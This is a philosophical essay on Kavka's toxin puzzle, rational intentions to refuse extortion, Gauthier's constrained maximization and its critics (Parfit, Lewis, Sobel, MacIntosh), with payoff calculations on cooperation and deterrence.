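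Kavka concluded that people cannot simply choose their intentions. If intentions were commands that people give themselves, the person offered the million dollars could give the command at midnight and collect the money. Kavka thinks intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, and that those reasons limit what we can intend as evidence limits what we can believe. If she could see that the sun was shining, an offer of a million dollars would not enable her to believe that it was raining. *Reasons to Intend* draws the same parallel in the terms that later philosophers use. It calls reasons for drinking "standard" reasons for intending to drink. The million dollars is a "non-standard" reason, because it makes the intention worth having whatever the value of drinking.

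### Trying to win the million

She might try to convince herself that she has to drink to be paid, even though the money would arrive before the time to drink. In Kavka's story, the recipient hopes to find that earlier recipients won the money only when they went on to drink, but learns that there were no earlier recipients. If she were superstitious enough, she could form the intention, and would then presumably drink. Giving up one true belief for a million dollars may be a good bargain, but her success would not show that someone who understands her situation can form the intention.

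Deceiving herself about her own mind is less promising. Mele (1992) observes in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* that a person convinced she will not drink might pretend, perhaps even to herself, that she intends to. But she would still lack the intention, so the scanner would not find one and she would get nothing. Even if unconscious intentions exist, she has no idea how to produce one.

A promise to drink would work better, if she made it to someone who would never release her. She could also arrange that, if she didn't drink, all her money would go by contract to her least favourite political party, or a hitman would kill her. Like the house buyer's bet, these arrangements would give her most reason to drink when the time came, so she could intend to drink. The billionaire forbids them for that reason, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. A promise to herself would be enough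 if she were one of the rare people who never let themselves off. There would then be no puzzle, because breaking the promise would be worse for her than a day of illness.

Perhaps the intention itself could give her a reason to drink, as a promise would. That depends partly on what intentions are. Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* describes "reductive" accounts, on which an intention consists of desires and perhaps beliefs. On one such account, to intend to drink is to believe that one probably will and to want to drink more than to do anything else. If so, the intention cannot add a reason to those that her desires and beliefs already supply. If an intention is something more, the reason it gives has to outweigh a day of illness, even though she could abandon the intention in the morning without losing anything or letting anyone down. And if deciding to do something were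 enough to make it rational, even foolish actions would become rational once someone decided on them.

Kavka thought it obvious that drinking would be irrational once the money was in the bank, but Gauthier has argued that someone who rationally forms the intention should go on to drink. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises this reply and a related one by McClennen.

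Mele also tests Kavka's claim that every intention rests on a reason for the act. He imagines a man, Ted, who is convinced that an evil genius will make him drink any non-fatal toxin near him, by trickery if need be, unless the genius knows that Ted will drink it on purpose. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted reasons that he is going to drink the toxin anyway, so he might as well intend to and be paid for it. He decides to stir it into a milk shake. He has no reason to drink the toxin, but he has nothing to gain by abandoning the intention either. It is not clear that the story is coherent. If Ted drinks intentionally, either people can do things intentionally for no reason or Ted has a reason after all. But the story suggests that, for the rest of us, the direct obstacle to forming the intention is our confidence that we will not drink. Having no reason to drink matters because it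 gives us that confidence.

*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* gives a somewhat different explanation, which is that the woman cannot form the intention because she believes that tomorrow she will have no motive that could explain her drinking. A motive does not have to be a good reason. Someone who knew he would drink out of bravado could therefore intend to drink, even if he thought it stupid.

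### Intending to refuse an extorter

An intention to refuse can be what Kavka calls a problematic intention, one that is bad to carry out but good to have on balance because of its autonomous effects. In the ransom case, suppose the extorter recognizes a refuser with probability 0.9 and then leaves him alone. Compared with always paying, the refuser saves 10 whenever he is recognized, so the autonomous effects are worth 9 on average. When he is not recognized, he loses 40 more by refusing than he would by paying, an average loss of 4. The intention is therefore worth having, by a margin of 5. At a recognition probability of 0.5, the autonomous effects are worth only 5 and the average loss from refusing rises to 20, so the intention is no longer worth having.

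Kavka restated his second and third paradoxes in terms of rationality alone, and in that form they apply to extortion. At 0.9 it would be rational for the target to intend to refuse, if he could. But he foresees that paying will be cheaper if a threat comes. If he is a straightforward maximizer with no reputation to protect and no penalty for paying, he expects to pay, so he cannot intend to refuse. It may then be rational for him to make himself less rational, as the man with the drug did.

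Other people may have less trouble intending to refuse. A shopkeeper who knows from experience that threats make him furious, and that he never gives in when furious, has good reason to expect to refuse. He can therefore intend to, even if he thinks when calm that paying would be wiser. A shopkeeper who wrongly believes that every extorter who is paid comes back the next week for twice as much can also intend to refuse. Neither calculates correctly at the moment of the threat, and each will go on refusing even when recognition is too unlikely to make it worthwhile.

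Unlike the billionaire's scanner, extorters can misjudge a target's intentions. A target who only seems determined to refuse may get the autonomous effects of that intention without having it, then pay quietly if the bluff fails. Kavka's problem is therefore most serious for targets whose intentions are easy to discover, such as a company whose attackers have spent a month reading its internal email.

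The same reasoning applies to the extorter. Alice's threat to press the button was also a conditional intention that would harm her if she carried it out. If she is fully rational and nothing binds her to the threat, then on Kavka's account she cannot intend to press the button. So a purely rational target who meets an extorter like her only once does not need an intention to refuse. He needs one against extorters who are angry or stubborn, or who have bound themselves to their threats.

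The moral side of the argument carries over less well. Kavka's defender would kill innocent people by following through, whereas a target who refuses and loses his own files harms nobody, and the wrong is entirely the extorter's. His refusal may be irrational, but it is not immoral, so the Wrongful Intentions Principle gives no objection to his intending it. Kavka also noted the opposite case, in which a nation that wanted revenge and did not care about foreign civilians could retaliate immorally without being irrational.

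In a reply to the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, Kavka said that people who can protect themselves only by putting others at risk may generally do so when the risk is small and the overall benefit is large. For example, someone who can escape a stick of dynamite only by throwing it out of the window may throw it, even though it could injure passers-by. He added that a person who faced the explosion instead would be morally better. By this standard, a refuser who bears all the risk himself has a stronger moral position than the nuclear defender.

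Often, however, the harm falls on someone else. If a mother refuses to pay kidnappers, the person in danger is her child. She would at worst be failing to prevent a killing, which most people think is less bad than killing. But she may still have conclusive moral reasons to pay a sum that she can afford. This creates a milder form of the first paradox. It could have been right for her to intend to refuse, if that would have kept the kidnappers away, but wrong to refuse once they have taken the child. A government also has moral reasons to refuse, because its payment may finance the next kidnapping.

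## Gauthier's constrained maximization

Kavka's rational target expects to recalculate when the threat arrives, but Gauthier thought that a rational agent could stop recalculating each time. He made his case mainly about promises, where both sides gain if both keep their word. He had been developing the theory for almost twenty years when he gave the lecture *The Incompleat Egoist* at Stanford in 1983. The book he was then finishing, *Morals by Agreement*, came out in 1986.

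### Hobbes's Foole

The sixth chapter of the book takes up a question from Hobbes's *Leviathan*, where a "Foole" says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking one is called injustice. But he asks whether breaking a covenant is sometimes reasonable, since reason tells every man to pursue his own good. The neighbour who already has his own house could ask the same about his promise to help build the second.

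Hobbes replied that a man who is ready to cheat risks discovery and exclusion from society, and that he would lose more by exclusion than he could gain by cheating. But Hobbes did not trust this argument to keep people honest, so he wanted a binding device, a sovereign with the power to punish them. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, calls this a political answer to the Foole and reads Gauthier's work as a search for a moral one, in which people hold themselves to their agreements.

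Gauthier argues that the Foole should apply the test of self-interest to the disposition an act comes from, not to each act. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, quotes Gauthier's description of a rational person who "chooses, on utility maximizing grounds, not to make further choices on those grounds".

### Two kinds of maximizer

Suppose two traders who will never meet again agree to swap goods. Each leaves a sealed box in one place and collects the other's from another, so neither can look inside the other's box before giving up his own. If both boxes are full, each trader gets a payoff of 2/3, and if both are empty, each gets 1/3. If only one box is full, the trader who left it gets 0 and the other gets 1.

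Whatever the other trader does, a trader does better by 1/3 by leaving an empty box. But if both reason this way, each gets 1/3 when each could have had 2/3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A straightforward maximizer leaves an empty box. A *constrained maximizer* sometimes looks for a joint strategy, a plan for the whole group, like a hunt in which each hunter has a particular part. She does her share provided that the plan would lead to a nearly fair and nearly optimal result if everyone followed it, and that she expects to benefit from it given what she believes about the people she is actually dealing with.

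The second condition makes her cooperation depend on her partner. If she thinks he is a straightforward maximizer, she leaves an empty box too. Without this condition, cheats would gain more from trading with her than honest traders would, and nobody would have a self-interested reason to become like her.

Gauthier insists that constrained maximization is not "straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise". The chain store stopped fighting when it had no rivals left to deter, but a constrained maximizer who has cooperated with a partner many times will also cooperate the last time if she expects the partner to do the same. She may even end up worse off than if she had never agreed to cooperate.

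The first condition, on fairness, protects her from bad bargains. Gauthier calls a person "broadly compliant" if she will keep to any deal that leaves her better off than no cooperation. Partners who know this will offer her very little. He therefore makes his constrained maximizer "narrowly compliant", so that she keeps only to deals close to fair and optimal. To judge fairness, he compares what each person concedes with the most she could have claimed, and picks the deal that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. If two people are both needed to earn a sum of money, they split it equally. The bargaining must also start from a position free of force and fraud, which excludes promises extracted by threats.

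### The argument for transparent agents

Suppose that half of all traders are constrained maximizers. The Foole might reason that a constrained partner gives him a payoff of 1 if he cheats and 2/3 if he doesn't, while a straightforward partner gives him 1/3 whichever disposition he has. He would then expect to average 2/3 as a straightforward maximizer and 1/2 as a constrained one.

Gauthier objects that in this calculation the constrained partner sends the Foole a full box, which she won't do if she can see that he is a cheat. Where everyone's disposition is visible, a straightforward maximizer gets 1/3 from every trade. A constrained maximizer gets 2/3 from half of her trades and 1/3 from the other half, for an average of 1/2.

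Real people cannot see each other's dispositions this clearly, as Parfit pointed out in response to an earlier version of the argument. Gauthier therefore assumed that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can tell what their dispositions are by "more than mere guesswork" but without certainty.

### How translucent people have to be

Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, goes through the calculation. Let the value of cheating a cooperator be 1, of mutual cooperation u″, of mutual non-cooperation u′, and of cooperating with a cheat 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, and p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let q′ be the chance that a constrained maximizer fails to recognise a straightforward one who does recognise her, so that he exploits her. (Gauthier writes this as plain q, which here already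 stands for the chance that an extorter recognises a refuser. He also uses u′ for the value of cooperating in his argument about transparent agents, and changes its meaning when he turns to translucent ones.)

Everyone can count on u′ unless something better or worse happens. A constrained maximizer gains u″ − u′ when she meets another and they recognise each other, which has probability rp. She loses u′ when she meets a cheat and he exploits her, which has probability (1 − r)q′. Her expected utility is

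u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)q′u′

A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − u′ when he meets a constrained maximizer and exploits her, so his expected utility is

u′ + rq′(1 − u′)

Hers is larger when rp(u″ − u′) is larger than rq′(1 − u′) + (1 − r)q′u′. Dividing both sides by rq′(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q′ > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′ / [r(u″ − u′)]

The first term on the right is the gain from cheating divided by the gain from cooperating. The second represents what constrained maximizers lose to cheats, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer. For the traders, u′ is 1/3 and u″ is 2/3, so the first term is 2. If half of the traders are constrained, the second term is 1 and p/q′ must exceed 3, so successful cooperation between two constrained maximizers must be more than three times as likely as exploitation when one of them meets a cheat.

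It is easier to judge whether this is realistic by considering how well people read strangers. Suppose everyone judges a stranger correctly with probability a, and the two traders' judgments are independent. Then p is a², q′ is a(1 − a), and p/q′ is a/(1 − a), which exceeds 3 when a exceeds three-quarters.

| Share of constrained maximizers, r | p/q′ must exceed | Accuracy a must exceed |
|---|---|---|
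| 0.1 | 11 | 92% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% |

Gauthier left out cases in which a constrained maximizer mistakes another for a cheat and exploits her by accident. Franssen (1994) included them in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. Counting every mistake either trader could make still gives a threshold of three-quarters for the sealed boxes, but the threshold would change if the payoffs were less evenly spaced.

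In the ransom case, the refuser's gain depended on whether extorters recognised him, not on how many other targets were refusers. A constrained maximizer needs other constrained maximizers as well as good judgment. If she is the only one, she gains nothing and loses whenever a cheat deceives her.

### Where the others' dispositions come from

The formula treats r as a fact that a person knows before choosing a disposition. Gauthier accordingly has the individual take other people's dispositions as fixed. Sobel (1987), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, asks what happens if they are not fixed, because other people are also choosing and may respond to his choice. Franssen concludes that the argument works only for a single rational actor who enters a population that simply follows rules.

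As the table shows, if everyone else is a constrained maximizer and people judge each other correctly more than two-thirds of the time, nobody gains by becoming a cheat. Such a population is stable, as Gauthier claimed, but so is a population of cheats, since a lone constrained maximizer does worse than the cheats around her. If people judge each other correctly 80% of the time, constrained maximizers do better than cheats only when they make up more than a third of the population. So the argument gives someone in a fairly honest society a reason to be honest, but doesn't show that rational people in Hobbes's state of nature, where there is no cooperation yet, would become honest. A small group of constrained maximizers might still get started by trading mainly with each other, because their success depends on how likely their own partners are to be constrained.

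The formula also assumes that people deal with each other in pairs, so that refusing to cooperate with a cheat hurts only him. Sobel describes a dilemma with three people, Row, Column and Level, in which everyone can see that Level is a straightforward maximizer. Row and Column still cooperate, because each of them gets 3 if they do and 2 if nobody cooperates. Level benefits without contributing, and does better than he would as a constrained maximizer. This is a serious problem for Gauthier, because it arises even when everyone is transparent.

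Uzan-Milofsky makes a similar point about athletes who agree not to take steroids. If one of them suspects that a single rival will break the agreement, he cannot take steroids against that rival and stay clean against everyone else. The same goes for paying tax and for using a road or a lighthouse, since it is hard to keep cheats from benefiting. A society could build a system to exclude them, but that would cost money, and Uzan-Milofsky objects that it would only replace Hobbes's system of enforcement with another.

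### Cooperators who cannot get started

Two constrained maximizers who recognise each other may still have trouble cooperating. Each will send a full box if the other will, which is equally consistent with both boxes being full and with both being empty. In *Constrained Maximization*, Sobel (1991) quotes Richmond Campbell's question about such a pair: "how are we any closer to a decision?"

Sobel found other cases where the rule breaks down. In some prisoner's dilemmas, two people do better on average if they toss a coin to decide who exploits the other than if both cooperate. Suppose that exploiting someone is worth 10, mutual cooperation 3, mutual non-cooperation 2, and being the victim 0. The coin gives each person an average of 5. The best joint strategy therefore requires a coin toss that both can see, which they may not have. Gauthier wrote to Sobel that people should not lose the chance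 to cooperate just because they lack a shared lottery, and Sobel sketches a revision of the rule to allow for this. He warns that such revisions have drawbacks.

Another repair is to let constrained maximizers explicitly agree on a plan, which seems to be enough for ordinary promises. Once two traders have told each other they will send full boxes, each has a reason to expect a full box from a partner of the right kind. Campbell's question is more troubling for people who have never spoken, since they can only guess which plan the other has in mind.

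### Cheats who look honest

A person could also try to look like a constrained maximizer without being one. Such pretenders raise q′ in the formula, but the formula assumes that people trust a cheat less often than an honest trader, which isn't true of a good pretender. Suppose half of the traders are constrained and people judge each other correctly 80% of the time. A constrained maximizer then gets 0.43 on average and an ordinary cheat gets 0.40, but a cheat whom others trust as often as they trust an honest trader gets 0.60.

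Gauthier replied that people who want the benefits of cooperation have to learn to detect insincerity. If they don't, constraint may seem irrational, but he thinks the irrationality lies in their failure to learn. This is reasonable advice, although cheats have as much reason to practise deceiving as honest people have to practise detecting them. Whether constraint benefits people depends on which group is more skilled, which is an empirical question. Uzan-Milofsky complains that Gauthier explains in detail how translucency would help his argument, but says little about whether people have it or how they develop it.

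*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) offers some indirect support. It assumes that a player who considers switching to defection believes the other player may notice, for instance by sensing his guilt. With this assumption, the model reproduces many experimental findings on the prisoner's dilemma and several other games. But the players' belief that others can see through them is enough to produce these results, even if it is false. The players in the model also cooperate because they fear that defecting would change what the others do. A straightforward maximizer could accept that reason, so the results do not show that people are constrained maximizers in Gauthier's sense.

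### How anyone would acquire the disposition

Even if the Foole accepts every calculation so far, he has learned only that he would be better off as a different kind of person. MacIntosh asks what this difference would consist of and finds that Gauthier's text supports two answers.

The disposition might be a permanent mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion acquired under hypnosis, that makes a person cooperate whatever he prefers at the time. It would have to be permanent, because a disposition that he could drop once his partner had cooperated would reassure nobody. The neighbour who promised to help build the second house would drop the disposition once his own house was finished. But Gauthier describes no such mechanism, and someone who needs one is in much the same position as the man who took the drug to resist the robber.

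The other answer is that the disposition is a new preference. The trader comes to care about dealing honestly with honest people, enough that she is no longer tempted to hand over an empty box. MacIntosh thinks that this fits Gauthier's argument better, even though many passages suggest that the disposition restrains her preferences. On this reading, she does what she most wants, so she is not constrained at all. The sealed boxes are no longer a prisoner's dilemma for her, because she now prefers cooperating with an honest partner to cheating one.

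Gauthier suggests that people might come to care in this way through upbringing, since he expects parents and society to train children to feel guilty when they cheat. This is a believable source of the disposition, and guilt might also make it visible. But MacIntosh points out that Gauthier treats these feelings as a possible result of rational compliance, not a requirement for it. They also don't help an adult Foole who doesn't feel guilty and wants to know why he should.

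Gauthier's main reply is that nobody has to literally choose a disposition. Sobel notes that Gauthier treated the choice as a heuristic device for expressing the idea that a rational disposition is one that serves the agent's aims. Gauthier also thought that reason itself can change a person's disposition, because a fully rational being can reflect on its standard for making decisions and revise it. Uzan-Milofsky doubts that many people could do this. She expects them to follow their own interest when it conflicts with the common one, and she does not think that calculating the overall benefit would motivate them enough to change. She also argues that Gauthier's idea of full rationality already contains the impartiality that he claims to derive from it.

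### Gauthier's later view

Gauthier stopped defending the details of *Morals by Agreement* in about 1993. Uzan-Milofsky reports that Gauthier came to think the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong starting point and that a theory of cooperation should begin with an assurance game. In an assurance game, each person would rather cooperate than cheat if the other cooperates, so the only difficulty is trust. Gauthier also moved closer to McClennen's idea that a rational agent can carry out a plan just because it adopted the plan rationally.

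Gauthier gave a fuller restatement in "Twenty-Five On" (2013), written for the book's anniversary, and in a companion paper. Hurley, in *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's selected papers, writes that Gauthier now rejected as a "dogma" the view that an action is rational only if it maximizes. His new standard was Pareto-optimality. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. Two empty boxes fail this test, since both traders would prefer two full ones. Gauthier found it implausible that fully rational people would leave such benefits unclaimed. In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), he writes that rational agents cooperate to bring about an agreed outcome and do not look for their best reply to each other.

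This version avoids some of the objections to the earlier one. An agent who reasons directly about what would be best for both sides does not have to instil a disposition in himself first, and he doesn't need to know r to see that two full boxes are better than two empty ones. But he still has to decide how to treat a partner who may not reason the same way. If he always sends a full box, cheats will exploit him, and if he sends one only to fellow cooperators, he has to be able to recognise them. *The Gauthier Contract (2017)* uses the problem of "civic defection" to argue that, even after these revisions, the theory is further from real circumstances than Gauthier supposed.

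The Foole also has less reason to accept Gauthier's 2013 argument than his 1986 one. In 1986 Gauthier tried to show that the Foole would do better, by his own standard of self-interest, as a constrained maximizer. In 2013 Gauthier rejected that standard. The Foole can agree that both traders would do better if both sent full boxes, and reply that he controls only what he sends.

Gauthier also challenges the Foole by comparing morality with friendship. A person who looks after his friends only when it benefits him is not really a friend, and so he misses what friendship offers. Gauthier thought that the benefits of a moral life were likewise open only to people who treat a promise as a reason in itself. This is convincing about friendship, because much of its value lies in caring about the friend. It is less convincing about a swap of sealed boxes, where a successful cheat gets everything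 the honest trader would have had and keeps his own goods as well.

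## Whether a useful disposition makes the act rational

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier argued against the Foole that an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition, even when another act would benefit the agent more at the time. By the same reasoning, if it is rational for a target of extortion to be disposed to refuse, it is rational for him to refuse. The inference is easiest to accept about promises, which most people think they should keep anyway. Gauthier had already applied it to a harder case, nuclear deterrence, in a 1984 paper.

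### Gauthier's argument about deterrence

Suppose a nation values peace at 1 and an attack followed by its own retaliation at 0. An attack that it leaves unanswered is worth u, which lies somewhere in between. If the nation has no policy of retaliating, the chance of an attack is y, and its expected utility is

(1 − y) + y · u

A policy of retaliating cuts the chance of an attack to x. Any attack that still comes ends in retaliation, which is worth 0, so the expected utility is 1 − x. The policy is better when 1 − x is larger than (1 − y) + y · u, or, rearranged, when

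(y − x)/y > u

The left side is the proportion of attacks the policy prevents. If u is 0.5 and the policy cuts the chance of an attack from 20% to 5%, it prevents three-quarters of attacks, and the nation's expected utility rises from 0.9 to 0.95.

The ransom case fits the same formula. Suppose being left alone is worth 1 and refusing a threat is worth 0. Paying loses 10 instead of 50, so it is worth 0.8. Extorters always threaten a target who pays, so y is 1, and they threaten a refuser with probability 1 − q. The formula then requires q to be above 0.8, the same break-even point as before.

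Kavka could agree with all of this. But Gauthier inferred that if it is rational to adopt the policy, it is also rational to retaliate when the attack comes, although by then retaliating does the nation no good. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) reconstructs his argument. A rational agent cannot intend to do something irrational. The nation can rationally intend to retaliate, because having that intention is best for it. Therefore it must be rational to retaliate. Kavka started from the same first premise but argued that because retaliating is irrational, a rational agent cannot intend it.

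MacIntosh objects that arguments like Gauthier's seem to infer that a claim is true from the fact that its truth would be useful. The nation would benefit if retaliating were rational, because its enemies would then believe its threats. It would benefit in the same way if its missiles never missed, but nobody would take that as evidence that they never miss.

Gauthier also argued that people who accept a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires, because to call an act irrational is to claim that nobody should perform it.

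### Lewis and the two acts

The philosopher David Lewis (1984) argued in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* that it can be right to form an intention to retaliate and wrong to carry it out, because these are two separate acts. He accepted that the first might cause the second if deterrence failed, but thought this sad rather than contradictory.

Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, adds that a deterrent policy need not involve retaliation, because if the policy succeeds, the retaliation never happens. A policy of being trustworthy does lead people to keep promises when doing so is worse for them, but they benefit from the disposition, and Parfit regards these acts as its unwelcome side-effects. Similarly, a patient can be right to take a drug that makes her sick without having any reason to welcome the sickness.

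The comparison with a drug fits a clear-headed refuser less well. Sickness happens to the patient, but the refuser has to choose to refuse, and he will look for a reason to do so. If Lewis is right that there is none, the refuser can foresee this, and he again faces Kavka's problem of how to form the intention at all. So Lewis's separate judgments answer the charge of inconsistency but don't show that a rational agent can form the useful intention.

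In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) agrees with Gauthier that someone who can justify a threat needs no separate justification for carrying it out. But he argues that using nuclear weapons and threatening to use them are both morally wrong. The link between making a threat and carrying it out therefore does not settle whether to accept both or reject both.

Lewis also thought the paradox had nothing to do with real nuclear deterrence. He compared it to a bargain in which the Devil offers to save seven other souls in exchange for yours. If you accept, you seem to be both a hero and one of the damned. Lewis thought a Christian should decline to solve this puzzle, because the Devil has no power to buy and sell souls. He found it just as preposterous that anyone could know, after a nuclear attack, that nothing was left to do except take revenge. The commander would know that there had been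 many explosions and roughly where some of them had been, but not how much of his country was left. Nor would he know whether a counterattack might destroy the enemy's remaining weapons or stop the war, so it might well be right to launch one.

Lewis concluded that a nuclear power does not need to intend a counterattack that would be wrong to carry out at the time, because even a counterattack aimed solely at unfired missiles would be terrible enough to deter an enemy.

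Some targets of extortion are in a similar position. A company whose files have been encrypted may not know whether the criminals' key works or whether they will demand more money later, and it may reasonably decide that refusing is best. But Lewis's solution does not work for ransom. A nuclear power that will strike back only if it seems right is still frightening, whereas an extorter has nothing to fear from a target who will refuse only if refusing seems best at the time. Such a target is a straightforward maximizer, and the extorter knows he can make paying the cheaper option.

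### A bomb and a coconut

Parfit tests Gauthier's inference on a desert island where two people can see each other's dispositions. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats. He hopes to make the other man his slave by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The other man can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer, who ignores every threat, whatever the consequences. This works until the threat-fulfiller, in a momentary lapse, threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut.

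It was reasonable for the second man to become a threat-ignorer. Whether it is now rational for him to die for a coconut depends on how Gauthier states his principle, and Parfit offers him several versions. They differ over when the disposition has to be useful:

- (A) It is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that this would make one's life go better.
- (B) It is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that acquiring it did make one's life go better.
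- (C) It is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that having it is making one's life go better.

If (A) is true, the threat-ignorer should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted this, writing in *Morals by Agreement* that he was "unmoved". (A) also implies that, in the ransom case, a refuser who reasonably believed that extorters would recognise him nine times in ten should still refuse the tenth time.

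Gauthier later moved to (B), which seems to avoid the problem. Once the threat-ignorer sees that his disposition is about to kill him, he can no longer believe that it has made his life go better, so he can hand over the coconut. Parfit therefore changes the story so that the man would have died some time ago, perhaps by obeying a fatal order, if he had not become a threat-ignorer. His disposition has made his life go better even if it kills him today, so (B) implies that he should let it kill him.

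Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed, so the man will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Gauthier would have to agree that it is now rational for the man to try to lose his disposition. But if keeping the disposition is irrational, it is hard to see why acting on it should still be rational.

Gauthier rejected the suggestion that the man should have adopted a subtler disposition, to ignore threats except when that would be disastrous, because any exception might have made the disposition less useful. In the ransom case, someone who usually refused but was known to give in to any threat above 1,000 would invite threats of 1,001. Parfit adds that if Gauthier allowed exceptions for threats, he would have to allow them for promises too, and honest people could then cheat whenever honesty became bad enough for them.

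The man may be unable to overcome his disposition, and Parfit accepts that this might exempt him from some kinds of criticism. But if only his own disposition stops him from handing over the coconut, his inability does not make keeping it rational.

By (C), the threat-ignorer should hand over the coconut, since his disposition now only harms him. Parfit thinks this is the right answer, but it defeats Gauthier's case for honesty. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement, but if they could later break it quickly and secretly, they would be better off losing their honesty just long enough to do so. In the ransom case, (C) supports refusing only when a refusal would influence later extorters, and a straightforward maximizer with a reputation to protect would also refuse in that case.

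MacIntosh describes a related objection by the philosopher Mark Vorobej, who applies Gauthier's standard to the nation a second time, just after the attack. The most useful disposition at that point is not to retaliate, so by Gauthier's own principle retaliating is irrational. Gauthier had replied that the nation took the risk of failure into account when it chose its policy, and that considering the risk again would count it twice. MacIntosh answers that the circumstances have changed, because deterrence might have worked when the nation chose its policy but cannot work after the attack.

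### Useful madness and useful beliefs

Parfit's story of the man who resists a robber by taking a drug comes from an example of Schelling's. Gauthier claimed that the man's crazy behaviour was rational, as well as his decision to take the drug, because the behaviour convinced the robber that threats were useless.

Parfit then removes this benefit from the story. The robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does, so nothing the man does afterwards affects the robber. While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. He benefits from having the disposition that leads to these acts, so on Gauthier's view they are rational. Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

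The example is good evidence against the general principle that useful dispositions make acts rational. A defender of refusing could adopt a narrower principle that covers only the acts a disposition must include to be useful. The man's disposition would have protected him equally well if he had left the manuscripts alone, but a disposition to refuse that never led to a refusal would not deter an extorter who could detect it. The threat-ignorer's refusal therefore meets the narrower condition, so the manuscripts example does not settle the coconut case.

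Gauthier also had a more abstract argument. On the standard Self-interest Theory, which Parfit calls S, an act is rational if it has the best expected result for the agent. On Gauthier's theory, which Parfit calls G, an act is rational if it comes from the disposition with the best expected result. Gauthier argued that people do better if they accept G, so replacing S with G is rational even according to S.

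Parfit answers that S also recommends acquiring useful dispositions when possible. Followers of S can agree with Gauthier about what kind of person to become, and disagree only about whether the later acts are rational. If they become trustworthy, they will sometimes act irrationally by their own standard, but it would also have been irrational not to become so.

Gauthier might reply that many people cannot become disposed to do what they think irrational, so they would first have to believe G. Parfit grants that this may be so, but it would show only that G is useful to believe. The philosopher Shelly Kagan explained the difficulty in a letter to Parfit. If S is true, G is false, because they contradict each other, and if S is false, it does not matter that S recommends believing G. Either way, the recommendation is no evidence for G.

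Gauthier later dropped S from the argument and defended G directly. Parfit thinks Gauthier still needed to assume that if it is in our interests to believe certain acts are rational, they are rational. Gauthier rejected this assumption. He imagined a demon who rewards people for their beliefs about rationality, and accepted that some of the rewarded beliefs would be false. Parfit's version of the demon rewards the belief that only people who are called Bertie and are wearing a pink bow tie act rationally. One person might also benefit from believing a theory and another from believing its opposite, and the two theories could not both be true.

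This is a strong objection to the argument as Parfit states it. A target of extortion may well do better if he believes that refusing is always rational, but the shopkeeper also did better by wrongly believing that every extorter comes back for twice as much.

### Gauthier's second thoughts

Gauthier (1994) had already produced a new theory, in *Assure and Threaten*, when Parfit finished his paper in 1994, but Parfit did not take it into account. In this theory, Gauthier rejects the comparison between acts and beliefs. A belief can be judged apart from the reasoning that leads to it, because it is either true or false. Gauthier denies that an act can be judged in a similar way, by whether it makes the agent's life go best from then on. He judges a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the commitments it makes possible, and calls an act rational if the best way of deliberating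 would select it.

Parfit could also invent a demon that rewards crazy ways of deliberating, and he thought crazy reasoning about facts would remain irrational even if it benefited the reasoner. But Gauthier no longer relies on the claim that a theory is true because it is useful to believe. He claims that to be rational is to deliberate in the way that best serves one's aims.

His main example, adapted from David Hume, concerns two farmers who both do better if they harvest together. One farmer's crops ripen next week and the other's the week after. The first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and will help only if he believes the first farmer will help in return. If the first farmer knows he will see no reason to help later, he cannot sincerely say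 he will help, so he harvests alone.

Gauthier wanted a rule that would let the farmer give his word and keep it, but it could not require people to keep their word whatever happened. Someone who foolishly promises to meet a friend tomorrow, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, can rationally break the promise if the meeting hardly matters. Gauthier then considered requiring people to keep only commitments that were rational to make. This was too lenient, because a buyer who irrationally offered $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50 could use his mistake as an excuse not to pay. Nobody who knew that he reasoned like this would sell him anything.

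Gauthier's solution was to compare keeping a commitment with never having made one. An agent should keep his commitment if he expects that to leave him at least as well off as he would have been without it, even if breaking it would be better still. Otherwise the commitment has proved foolish, and he should do whatever is now best. So the buyer should pay the $100 if the thing is worth at least that much to him.

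| Commitment | Never having made it | Keeping it now | Breaking it now | Rational to keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer's assurance, after the neighbour has helped | Harvests alone | Gets help and returns it | Gets help and gives none | Yes |
| Intention to drink the toxin, after payment | No money | $1 million and a day of illness | $1 million | Yes |
| Threat that has failed | Puts up with what he threatened to prevent | Puts up with it and pays for carrying out the threat | Puts up with it | No |
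| One-off commitment to refuse in the ransom case, after a threat | Loses 10 | Loses 50 on average | Loses 10 | No |

Gauthier answers people who think it mad to drink the toxin with a story about a binding device. Suppose the billionaire's test allowed you to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer that released the toxin in the morning. You would surely accept a miserable night for a million dollars. Gauthier thinks it must then be rational simply to make up your mind to drink, which earns the same money without the straps. The objector can reply that the straps, unlike making up your mind, prevent you from reconsidering in the morning.

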